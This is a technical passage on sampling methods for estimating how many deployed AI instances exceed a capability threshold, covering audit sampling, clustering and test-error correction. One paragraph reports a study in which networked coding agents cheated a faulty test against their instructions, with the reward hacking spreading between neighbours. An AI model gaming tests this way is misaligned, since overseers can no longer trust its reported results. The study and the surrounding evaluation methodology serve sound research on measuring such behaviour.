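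Basu's (1971) circus example shows how an estimate can fail when the chances of selection are unrelated to the quantity being measured. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, an average elephant, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice, so they give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each other elephant a chance of 1 in 4,900. They draw Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of his weight. Had they drawn Jumbo, the biggest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The method is unbiased over all possible draws, but every draw gives an absurd estimate.

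A common fix, the *Hájek estimator*, divides the weighted findings by the sum of all the weights in the sample. It would have multiplied either elephant's weight by 50. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that it often has a smaller error than Horvitz–Thompson but can be badly biased when rarely selected units are also the unusual ones. It would not be enough to correct the assessor's estimate here, which would fall only from 28% to 22%.

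The assessor can prevent tiny inclusion probabilities by setting a minimum volume before the draw, such as that of a typical light user, and treating every instance below it as having that volume. No weight can then be much above 28,000, and the estimate stays unbiased because the weights reflect the selection chances actually used. This is better than reducing a huge weight after seeing the result, which would introduce a bias.

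### How auditors sample money

*Monetary-unit sampling* treats each euro or dollar in the accounts as a sampling unit. The auditor picks euros at a fixed interval and examines the whole account or transaction that contains each one.

The European Commission's guidance works through an audit of 3,852 publicly funded operations worth €4.2 billion in total. The auditor plans 77 checks and divides the total value by 77 to get a cut-off of €54.5 million. The auditor checks all eight operations above the cut-off. The other 3,844 are worth €3.41 billion, and dividing that by the remaining 69 checks gives an interval of €49.5 million. The auditor shuffles these operations, adds up their values in order, and draws a random starting point, in this case €22.0 million. The first operation selected is the one that contains the 22.0 millionth euro, the next contains the 71.5 millionth, and so on.

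The auditor adds up the errors in the eight large operations, which total €7.6 million. For each of the 69 others, the auditor divides the error by the operation's value. Multiplying the sum of these fractions by the interval gives a projected error of €54.2 million for the smaller operations. The total error is 1.5% of spending, below the permitted 2%, but its upper limit is 2.9%, so the audit is inconclusive.

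### The Stringer bound

That upper limit relies on estimates following a normal curve, a poor assumption when most items contain no error. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports simulations with 100 items checked and a 1% error rate, in which the true total exceeded the upper limit of a 95% interval 48.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. If the sample contains no errors, the calculated uncertainty is zero. In 1963, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented a bound that avoids both problems.

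The *taint* of an item is its error as a fraction of its recorded value. Let $u_i$ be the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for $i$ findings in $n$ tests, and let $t_{(1)}, t_{(2)}, \dots$ be the taints from largest to smallest. The *Stringer bound* on the erroneous share of the money is

$$u_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - u_{i-1})\,t_{(i)}.$$

With 300 picks, $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 0.99%, 1.57% and 2.08%. If two picks have taints of 50% and 20%, the bound is 1.4%; counting both as completely wrong would raise it to 2.1%. If no picks have errors, the bound is $u_0$, the ordinary bound for a sample with no findings.

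Research has mostly found the Stringer bound too cautious, which can lead an auditor to reject sound accounts. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, simulated audits of 10,000 accounts. When 2% of the accounts were overstated by 10% to 30% and the auditor made 100 picks, the bound was above the true error in every simulated audit, and its average was 3.9 times the 95th percentile of the ordinary estimates. With 500 picks, and 10% of accounts overstated by 50% to 70%, that ratio fell to 1.08. Their alternative bound is usually tighter, but in one setting where a few accounts were completely wrong, it was above the true error only 86% of the time. It also gives no bound when the sample contains no errors.

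Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, explain that the Stringer bound is conservative in large samples at any confidence level above 50%. They also show that a simpler method does better in large samples. It randomly rounds each taint to 0 or 1, so that a 30% taint counts as a full error 30% of the time. The Stringer bound then becomes the exact binomial bound, which holds at every sample size. In capability tests, every taint is already 0 or 1 because an instance is either above the threshold or not, so the excess caution that troubles auditors mostly disappears. Partial taints would arise only in cases such as a tenant with half its tokens going through a capable adapter and half through another one.

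### From euros to tokens

Suppose the 400 business tenants together process 600 billion tokens a month and the assessor wants 300 picks, which makes the interval 2 billion tokens. The assessor shuffles the tenants, adds up their volumes, and draws a starting point, say 1.3 billion. The assessor then tests the adapters of the tenants whose ranges contain the tokens numbered 1.3 billion, 3.3 billion, 5.3 billion and so on. If all the tested adapters are below the threshold, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that adapters above it process at most about 1% of the total volume.

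If 20 tenants hold 70% of the adaptation volume, about 210 of 300 picks weighted by volume will fall on them. Each tenant needs only one test, however often it is picked, so those 210 picks require at most 20 tests. The other 90 picks add at most 90 more, so the assessor runs at most about 110 tests instead of 300.

Suppose one of the 20 large tenants has 21 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the total, and its adapter is above the threshold. The assessor was certain to test this tenant, so its share involves no sampling error and can be added directly to the 0.98% bound for the smaller tenants, giving 4.5%. Counting the tenant's ten or so picks as ten independent findings would push the bound above 5%.

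Certainty would require more tests. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, point out that an auditor who wants no risk of error should test items from largest to smallest until the rest is small enough to ignore. If the 150 smallest tenants hold 0.9% of the volume, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% means testing the other 250. They also provide bounds that remain valid if the auditor checks them after every test and stops once they are tight enough.

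The assessor can weight selection by memory updates instead of tokens. A clean sample would then show that at most about 1% of all updates belong to instances above the threshold. Updates track adaptation more closely than tokens do, but the share of updates is a weaker measure of how much work capable instances do.

### Share of use or share of instances

Even if capable adapters account for at most 1% of use, there could be a very large number of them. All 150 of the smallest tenants could be above the threshold, and the 300 picks would still miss every one of them about 7% of the time. By contrast, if a simple random sample of 110 tenants found no adapter above the threshold, at most nine adapters could be above it, but those nine might belong to the largest tenants and account for almost a third of all use.

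If 1,000 picks were made from the personal fleet in proportion to volume and none showed the capability, capable instances would account for at most 0.30% of use. They could still make up as much as 0.84% of instances, since they could all belong to light users. An equal-chance sample of the same size with the same result would lower that limit to 0.30% of instances.

The bound on use is the better one for an ability to write convincing scam messages, because the harm grows with the number of messages. Content moderators already measure harm this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Thompson, 2026) defines prevalence as the fraction of user views that went to violating content, and favours widely seen and risky items when sampling. The share of instances is more relevant if one short session could do great damage.

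The Stringer bound, used in auditing, assumes that an account can't be overstated by more than its recorded value, so overlooking a €100 account misses at most €100 of error. A tenant's token count doesn't limit the damage it can cause in the same way. For severe capabilities, the assessor should therefore add an equal-chance sample of the small tenants or test them all.

### Wrong volumes and split accounts

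If the provider's logs are wrong, the assessor can still estimate the number of capable instances without bias, because the weights depend on the selection chances used, not the true volumes. Errors affect the bound on use more, because it covers only recorded use. If the log shows 0.1 billion tokens for a tenant that actually has 6 billion, the tenant has a 5% chance of selection instead of certainty, although it accounts for about 1% of real use. Volumes also go out of date, so the assessor should use those from the time the snapshots were frozen.

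If selection is proportional to adaptation volume, an instance with a recorded volume of zero can never enter the sample. It may be a new instance with a powerful skill already installed, or one whose logs are missing. Auditors have the same problem with zero-balance accounts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) treats items with zero or negative values as a separate population. An assessor can likewise group the zero-volume instances separately and draw an equal-chance sample from them.

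Tenants may also split their use across several accounts, either for ordinary reasons such as having separate departments or to avoid attention. Suppose a tenant divides 6 billion tokens equally among 60 accounts, each with a 5% chance of selection. The sample still includes at least one of them about 95% of the time. If all 60 use the same adapter, little changes. But if each has its own adapter and only one is above the threshold, the assessor will probably miss it, whereas a single account with 6 billion tokens would certainly have been tested. The bound on total use still holds, because that one adapter processes only 0.1 billion tokens. To learn about the tenant as a whole, the assessor should link accounts by billing details and adapter identifiers before the draw, then test every distinct adapter at each selected tenant.

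## What if many users share one adapter or memory?

So far, each tenant has counted as one instance because all its employees use the same adapter. Suppose the provider also gives each of the tenants' 2 million employees a personal memory. Each employee then has a separate instance that combines the tenant's adapter with that person's memory. An assessor picks 50 of the 400 tenants at random, tests the instances of 20 randomly chosen employees at each, and finds none above the threshold. For simplicity, assume at first that every tenant has 5,000 employees.

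The upper bound would be 0.3% if the 1,000 results were independent, but they come from only 50 adapters. If the adapter alone determines whether an instance has the capability, 19 of the 20 tests at each tenant are redundant, and the assessor has learned no more than from 50 tests.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, is the proportion of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tenants. At $\rho=0$, two instances from the same tenant are no more alike than two from different tenants. At $\rho=1$, all of a tenant's instances give the same result. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* gives examples from household surveys. Within villages, the correlation is near zero for age and sex, but it can be high for access to a village clinic, because either everyone in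 the village has access or nobody does. The correlation would also be high for a capability that comes from a tenant's adapter, because all the tenant's users share it.

When the assessor tests $m$ instances per tenant, each result is correlated with $m-1$ others. Adding up these correlations shows that the variance of the average is larger than under a simple random sample of the same size by the factor

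$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The statistician Leslie Kish named such a ratio of variances the *design effect* in 1965. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would be equally precise. For 20 employees at each of 50 tenants, the results are:

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no findings |
|---|---|---|---|
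| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

Testing more employees at the same tenants would barely help. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size could not exceed 167, even if the assessor tested every employee at all 50 tenants. Testing 10 employees at each of 100 tenants would raise the effective sample size to 270.

The loss of precision comes from how the assessor drew the sample, not from similarity alone. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, makes this point, citing Abadie and colleagues. A simple random sample of 1,000 from a single list of all 2 million employees would still support the 0.3% bound, but those 1,000 employees would work for about 367 tenants, and each tenant might require its own contract and security review.

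### Why the bound is only approximate

The design effect compares variances, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound depends on the probability of each possible number of findings. Fleets with the same correlation can have very different chances of producing a clean sample. Three invented fleets with a correlation of 0.3 illustrate this:

- In a few tenants, about 31% of instances are above the threshold, and there are none elsewhere. The bound is 1.8%.
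- The share varies smoothly between tenants, following a Beta distribution. The bound is 1.0%.
- In 30% of tenants the adapter determines every result, and in the rest only personal memory matters. The bound is 0.4%.

The approximate figure of 2.0% is therefore conservative if the correlation really is 0.3. The 5.8% bound holds for any correlation, so an assessor who knows nothing about the correlation can report it. If a share $x$ of a tenant's instances is above the threshold, 20 tests miss all of them with probability $(1-x)^{20}$, which is never more than $1-x$, the chance that a single test misses. If the adapter fully determines the result, the hypergeometric calculation lowers the bound slightly, to 21 of the 400 tenants (5.25%).

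Standard procedures can fail badly when there are no findings. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) describes how the US health statistics agency uses the effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula. With no cases, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined, so the agency uses the actual sample size and flags the result for a statistician to review. Here, an assessor who followed the rule but skipped the review would report 0.3%, as if the tests were independent.

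*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for groups of related test questions. These have a similar problem, because they are zero if every result is the same. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) instead favours a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. This model gives a bound after a clean sample, but the bound depends heavily on the prior for the correlation within groups, since identical results contain little information about it.

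### Estimating the correlation from scores

An assessor who has kept the scores can use them to estimate how similar colleagues' instances are. Suppose there are 20 scores from each of 50 tenants, the variance within a tenant is 81, and the variance of the tenant averages is 40. Chance differences between employees would account for about 81/20, or 4, of that 40. The other 36 comes from real differences between tenants, so the correlation between colleagues' scores is 36/(36 + 81), or 0.31. With 50 tenants, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.3 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which puts the approximate bound between 1.4% and 2.5%.

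The correlation between scores can differ from the correlation between pass-or-fail results. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) used data on diabetes patients at 430 British general practices. The correlation within practices was 0.032 for a blood-sugar measure, but 0.026 for whether patients were above a cut-off, as about a third were. Martin and colleagues also warn that some software reports the correlation for an unobserved continuous scale, which analysts should not put directly into the design effect.

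The difference can be much larger for a rare capability. If scores followed a normal curve with a correlation of 0.3, and 1% of instances were above the threshold, the pass-or-fail correlation would be only about 0.05. But the actual distribution could be far from normal. One tenant might train its adapter on exploit code and push all its employees' instances above the threshold, even though personal memory explains most of the variation in ordinary scores. The pass-or-fail correlation would then be close to 1.

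The assessor can look for signs of this by recalculating the correlation at several lower cut-offs that some instances exceed. If the correlation rises with the cut-off, shared adapters probably matter more near the threshold. Testing each sampled adapter once with an empty personal memory also helps. Neither check can prove what happens above the highest score observed, so the report should include the 5.8% bound alongside any lower figure.

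### Choosing tenants, then users

Picking tenants and then employees within them is called *two-stage sampling*. The best number of employees per tenant depends on costs. If adding a tenant costs $C$ times as much as adding an employee at a tenant already in the sample, Kalton and colleagues give the optimum as

$$m = \sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

In their example, adding a district costs as much as adding 16 households and the correlation is 0.05, so surveyors should visit about 17 households per district. With the same cost ratio and a correlation of 0.3, an assessor should test about six employees per tenant. The money for testing 20 employees at each of 50 tenants would pay for testing six at each of 81. The number of tests would fall from 1,000 to 486, but the effective sample size would rise from 149 to 194, and the bound that requires no assumption about the correlation would fall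 from 5.8% to 3.6%. Spending the same money on testing one employee at each of 105 tenants would lower that bound further, to 2.8%.

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, note that planners often choose a cautious value for an uncertain correlation, although this can make a trial larger than necessary. An assessor who assumes a high correlation will visit more tenants and test fewer people at each, which also protects against a wrong guess.

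Animal-health surveys use two-stage sampling to look for rare diseases, but a survey plan can overstate what it will detect. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, proposes testing 30 deer or related animals in each of up to 100 areas over three years. It describes the 3,000 tests as enough to detect an overall prevalence of 0.1% with 95% confidence. That would be right if the 3,000 animals were independent. But if the disease were present in 1% of areas and infected 10% of the animals there, the overall prevalence would still be 0.1%, and the survey would miss the disease about 38% of the time. An assessor sampling AI instances should therefore state the smallest share of tenants, and the smallest share of instances within an affected tenant, that the plan is meant to detect.

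Real tenants also differ in size. If every tenant has the same chance of selection and contributes 20 employees, the sample will over-represent people at small companies. The assessor can correct this by selecting tenants in proportion to staff numbers, as auditors select accounts by value, and then testing the same number of employees at each. Every employee then has the same 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. A tenant with more than 40,000 staff is certain to be selected, so it needs more than 20 tests to keep the same rate. One with 50,000 staff would need 25.

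If the number of tests varies between tenants, calculating the design effect from the average number per tenant underestimates the loss of precision. Kalton and colleagues give an example with samples of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40. The average is 20, but the appropriate figure is the sum of the squares divided by the sum, which is 26. At a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 8.5 instead of 6.7.

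### Adapters, team memories and personal memories

An instance can have more than two layers. A company's adapter might apply to all its staff, a shared memory to each team, and a personal memory to each employee. Suppose the adapter accounts for 30% of the variance in results, the team memory for another 30%, and the personal memory for the rest. The correlation between results from two colleagues' instances is then 0.3 if they are on different teams and 0.6 if they are on the same team.

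If the assessor tests $m$ employees per tenant, with $u$ from each selected team, the design effect becomes

$$D = 1 + (u-1)\rho_{\text{team}} + (m-u)\rho_{\text{tenant}}.$$

Testing 20 people from one team at each of the 50 tenants gives an effective sample size of only 81. Testing five people from each of four teams raises it to 127, and testing one person from each of 20 teams raises it to 149. The assessor should therefore spread the tests across teams unless reaching an extra team takes a lot of time or money.

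This calculation adds up the layers' separate contributions, but the layers may interact. For example, an adapter might make a model better at using a debugging tool, and this might matter only for an employee whose memory contains detailed notes on a vulnerable program. Testing the adapter and the memory separately could miss a capability that appears only in combination, so the full test has to use the complete instance. If an instance is above the threshold, repeating the test with each layer removed can show which layers are responsible and who else might have the same capability.

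Different companies can also use some of the same components. If 30 tenants install the same skill from a public library, their instances may be alike even though their adapters differ. The provider's records should show which adapters, team memories and skills each instance loads, so the assessor can test the most widely shared ones directly.

### When the whole fleet changes together

A result from a random sample is valid however similar the instances were at the time of the snapshot, but a later change that affects all of them can make it out of date. Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 of the provider's 10 million personal instances at random and finds none above the threshold but 40 within five points of it. If an update to the base model then raised every score by five points, about 4% of the population, or 400,000 instances, would reach the threshold at once. A larger sample would not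 prevent this. The assessor should state which version of the base model each bound applies to, and can use the recorded scores to estimate how many instances would cross the threshold after an improvement of a given size.

Changes can also spread between instances that can read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In one of the 17 experiments, Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see code from six neighbours. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

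The experiment measured whether the networked agents would break a rule, not whether they had become more capable at difficult tasks. They all used the same model with fixed weights. The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, a new agent that received only an earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% otherwise. Results also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

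Still, a shared record that spreads a forbidden shortcut could also spread a useful method. Vaid found some evidence for this among agents working alone. When they saw a working cheat as anonymous code, 12 of 60 cheated, up from 4 of 60. A snapshot should therefore include any team record or shared memory the instance can read, because testing the instance without it could give a different result.

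If an instance is above the threshold, the assessor should also test others that share its memory or exchange work with it. The assessor should leave those results out of the estimate for the fleet because those instances were not chosen at random.

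## How do errors in each instance's test change the estimate?

The bounds so far assume that the full test never puts an instance on the wrong side of the threshold, but a short test often does. Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of tasks, and an instance would solve 40% of all the tasks the assessor could set. If the assessor gives it 50 of those tasks, chosen at random, it has about a 10% chance of solving 25 or more. If every instance in the fleet were this capable, about 98 in a sample of 1,000 would reach the threshold, although the true share is zero.

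*False alarms* like these are common only among instances fairly close to the threshold. An instance that truly solves 30% of tasks reaches 25 out of 50 about 0.2% of the time, and one that solves 20% does so about twice in a million tests. The opposite error is a *miss*. An instance that truly solves 55% of tasks scores below 25 about 20% of the time. Longer tests make both errors rarer. With 200 tasks, the instance that solves 40% reaches the threshold about 0.3% of the time.

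Outsiders need to know the number of tasks to judge how much luck affected a score, but developers don't always publish it. In Fortune (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical report released with the model, did not even give the number of test items in an internal hallucination benchmark.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

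A test's *sensitivity*, $Se$, is the chance that it flags an instance that is truly above the threshold. Its *specificity*, $Sp$, is the chance that it clears one that is truly below, so the false-alarm rate is $1-Sp$. If a share $p$ of the fleet is above the threshold, the test will on average flag a share

$$f = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $f = (Se+Sp-1)\,p + (1-Sp)$, and therefore

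$$p = \frac{f+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. If the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 30 of 1,000 personal instances (3%), the corrected share is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. This lowers the estimate for the fleet from 300,000 instances to 128,000. About 13 of the 1,000 sampled instances are truly above the threshold, and the test correctly flags ten of them, so the other 20 flags are false positives.

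The correction can also raise an estimate. *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* gives the example of a tapeworm in Poland, where 16.5% of samples tested positive but the true prevalence was about 18.6%, because misses outnumbered false alarms. With the test in the invented example, the correction would raise the estimate only if more than 9% of instances were above the threshold, so for rare capabilities the raw count will usually be too high.

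If the instances had unequal chances of selection, the assessor can put the weighted flagged share into the same formula. *From case counts to probability sampling* does this with simulated surveys of an epidemic. False alarms distort the estimate more in such samples because each one counts with its full weight. In the earlier Neyman allocation, a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 12 of the 608 instances from light users and add 1.8 percentage points to an estimate of 0.3%. If heavy users' instances tend to score closer to the threshold, their false-alarm rate will be higher, and each stratum will need its own correction.

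### When most flags could be false alarms

The correction becomes unreliable when the false-alarm rate is close to the flagged share. With 3% of instances flagged and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected share is 2.5% if the false-alarm rate is 1%, 1.3% if it is 2% and zero if it is 3%. At 4%, the corrected share is below zero, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less here. With a 2% false-alarm rate, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% would only raise the estimate from 1.3% to 1.7%.

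*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which correcting for test errors lowers an estimate and leaves it very uncertain. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. If the error rates had been known exactly, the standard error would have been 1.6 points.

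An assessor of AI instances would face the same problem. To estimate the error rates, the assessor needs *calibration* instances whose true status is known, for example from a much longer test. Suppose the short test wrongly flags four of 200 instances known to be below the threshold and correctly flags 80 of 100 known to be above it. If these error rates were exact, the upper confidence bound on the corrected estimate of 1.3% would be about 2.6%. Including the uncertainty in the error rates raises the bound to 3.4%, above the uncorrected estimate.

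*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that most of the intervals it considers treat the error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in them but performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation. The 3.4% comes from a later method by Lang and Reiczigel, which adds a few imaginary results to each count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and derive a formula for how many calibration instances should come from each side of the threshold. In this example, the formula suggests about ten instances known to be below the threshold for each one known to be above it, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

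### Misses and clean samples

Misses weaken a result with no findings. If 1% of instances are above the threshold and the test has a sensitivity of 70%, each random draw has only a 0.7% chance of producing a finding. The number of clean tests needed for a 1% bound then rises from 299 to

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.7\times0.01)} \approx 427.$$

At a sensitivity of 50%, the number of clean tests needed to bound prevalence below 1% with 95% confidence rises to 598. The rule of three becomes roughly $3/(n\,Se)$, where $n$ is the number of instances tested and $Se$ is the sensitivity, so 299 clean tests at 70% sensitivity give an upper bound of 1.4%.

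Even testing all 400 tenant adapters can miss some that are above the threshold. If two were above it, a test with 70% sensitivity would miss both 9% of the time. After one round in which no adapter tested above the threshold, the assessor could rule out three or more capable adapters with 95% confidence, but not two. Three such rounds would rule out even one, if errors were independent between rounds.

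With a specificity of 98%, however, 427 tests of a perfectly safe fleet would produce eight or nine false alarms on average, and only about one assessment in 5,600 would produce none. The assessor therefore needs a way to check the flagged instances.

### Testing flagged instances again

Only about a third of the 30 flagged instances in the example are truly above the threshold. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this proportion the *positive predictive value*, which depends on both the test and how common the condition is. If 20% of the fleet were above the threshold, about 91% of flags from the same test would be correct.

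Suppose the assessor gives the 30 flagged instances a second test with the same error rates but new tasks, and counts only those flagged twice. About eight of the ten truly capable instances would remain, and probably none of the 20 false alarms. This takes 30 extra tests and lowers the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.04%, but it also lowers the sensitivity from 80% to 64%, because a capable instance now has two chances to be missed. A 1% bound would require 467 clean results under this rule. If the second test were long enough to be almost free of errors, 373 would be enough.

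Flagged instances should be retested on new tasks, because the same tasks would tend to reproduce a lucky high score. The assessor should also fix the retesting rule in advance and apply it to every flagged instance. Otherwise, a provider could keep retesting each instance until it scored below the threshold, which would eventually clear many capable instances.

### Separating true spread from noise

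Instead of classifying each instance, the assessor can estimate how much the instances truly differ. If instance $i$ solves a share $p_i$ of tasks in the long run and gets $t$ independent tasks, the variance of the observed scores is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{t}.$$

Suppose a large sample of instances averages 40% on 50 tasks each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 4 points. If the true success rates follow a normal curve, about 13% of instances will score at least 25 out of 50, but only 0.7% have a true success rate above 50%.

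*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) uses coins to show why such an inference is possible even when no single unit can be measured well. Suppose we flip each of many coins twice, and about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and the rest land once each way. Two flips tell us very little about any single coin, but we would see this pattern only if nearly all the coins were fair. If half the coins always landed heads and half always landed tails, no coin would give a mixed result.

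Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace the problem to F. M. Lord's work on psychological tests in the 1960s. They choose the distribution of true success rates that makes the observed scores most probable, without assuming that the distribution is normal. They measure error as the average distance the estimated success rates would have to move to match the true ones. When each instance attempts $t$ tasks, the raw scores have an error of about $1/\sqrt t$ no matter how many instances the assessor tests, while this method can reduce the error to about $1/t$. Every method has an error above $1/(4t)$ for some fleets, however large the sample.

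For 50 tasks, that floor is half a percentage point. This is good for estimating the fleet average, but the average can easily miss a small capable group, since moving 1% of instances from a success rate of 45% to 55% changes it by only a tenth of a point. Assuming a normal curve is as risky here as in a variables plan. A fleet in which half the instances truly solve 36% of tasks and half solve 44% has almost the same mean and spread as the one above, and about 13% of its instances would also score 25 or more, but none have a true success rate above the threshold. Separating spread from noise can therefore show that an apparent tail is mostly luck, but it cannot determine the exact share of instances above the threshold.

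### More tasks or more instances?

With a fixed budget, giving each instance more tasks means testing fewer instances. Banks face the same tradeoff when they estimate the chance of a large loss. They simulate many possible futures for the market, then run further simulations within each future to estimate what their portfolio would be worth. The futures correspond to instances, and the simulations within each future correspond to tasks.

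Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, show that noise usually inflates the estimated share of cases above a high threshold, by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs per case. Testing more instances cannot reduce this bias. The table applies this result to the fleet, assuming a true share of 0.7%, a normal spread and a budget of 500,000 task attempts.

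| Instances | Tasks each | Average share that reaches the threshold | Standard error, in points | Total error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 13.0% | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 3.3% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The largest sample gives by far the worst estimate, although its small standard error makes it look the most precise. Gordy and Juneja find that, as budgets grow, the number of tasks per instance should rise with the cube root of the budget, and the number of instances with the square of that cube root. An assessor with eight times as much money should therefore use twice as many tasks per instance and four times as many instances. If the average instance were much further below the threshold, false alarms would be rare and shorter tests would be enough.

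Gordy and Juneja also reduce the bias with a *jackknife*, which compares the estimate from all the inner runs with estimates from parts of them. In the example, 1.07% of instances reach the threshold on 1,000 tasks, and 1.56% would do so on half of them. Halving the test adds 0.49 percentage points, so the full test's estimate is probably too high by a similar amount, and subtracting that amount gives 0.58%.

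Testing is more efficient when instances near the threshold get more tasks than the others. The algorithm in Broadie, Du and Moallemi's *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation* (2011) always assigns the next run to the case where it is most likely to change the estimated share. An instance that has solved 10 of its first 50 tasks would get no more for a while, and one that has solved 24 would get many. The bias then shrinks almost as fast as the inverse square of the average number of runs, and some of the paper's finance examples improved by up to a factor of 100. An assessor could get much of this benefit by giving instances near the threshold two or three extra batches of tasks.

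Few capability tests have 1,000 different tasks, though. The skills benchmark described earlier had only seven cybersecurity tasks. Repeating the same tasks averages out the randomness in an instance's answers, but not the luck of which tasks were chosen for the test.

### When a language model grades the answers

Capability tests with written answers often use another language model as the grader, which adds further error. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the grader recognises 90% of correct answers but accepts 30% of wrong ones. With this grader, an instance that truly solves 40% of tasks would score 54% on average. Adding tasks would only make that instance more certain to pass a 50% threshold. The assessor would have to raise the threshold to 60%, the average score of an instance that truly solves half the tasks.

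Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to this problem, using human labels to estimate the grader's error rates. In the simulation, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The correction also reduced the error on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. But none of the graders they examined there was accurate enough to beat estimating the score directly from the same number of human labels.

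*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to correct GPT-5.4's judgments of whether paired items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The researchers used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs and included the uncertainty about both rates in their intervals. They acknowledge that this assumes the same error rates for every pair.

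That assumption can fail badly when the answers come from different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a grader that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of the two models, a correction that used shared error rates gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

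Adapted instances of a single base model probably differ less than Qwen and Gemma do, but memory can change an instance's style, vocabulary and level of detail, any of which might affect a grader. Calibrating the grader only on the released model would therefore be risky. The assessor should have people check some answers from many different instances, and compare the grader's error rates for light users, heavy users and tenants.

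An alternative, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the average human label in the calibration set and adds the grader's average score on the test set minus its average score on the calibration set. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more precise than Rogan–Gladen, but Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the true share differs between the two sets. Prediction-powered inference suits an assessment in which people check a random subsample of the same fleet's answers. Rogan–Gladen suits a calibration set in which capable instances are overrepresented, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

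### Misses that every instance shares

We have assumed so far that the chance of missing a capability in one instance is independent of the others. This may not hold, because all personal instances share a base model and the assessor normally uses the same prompts, tools and number of attempts on each. If this *elicitation* is too weak to bring out a capability, the test may miss it in every instance.

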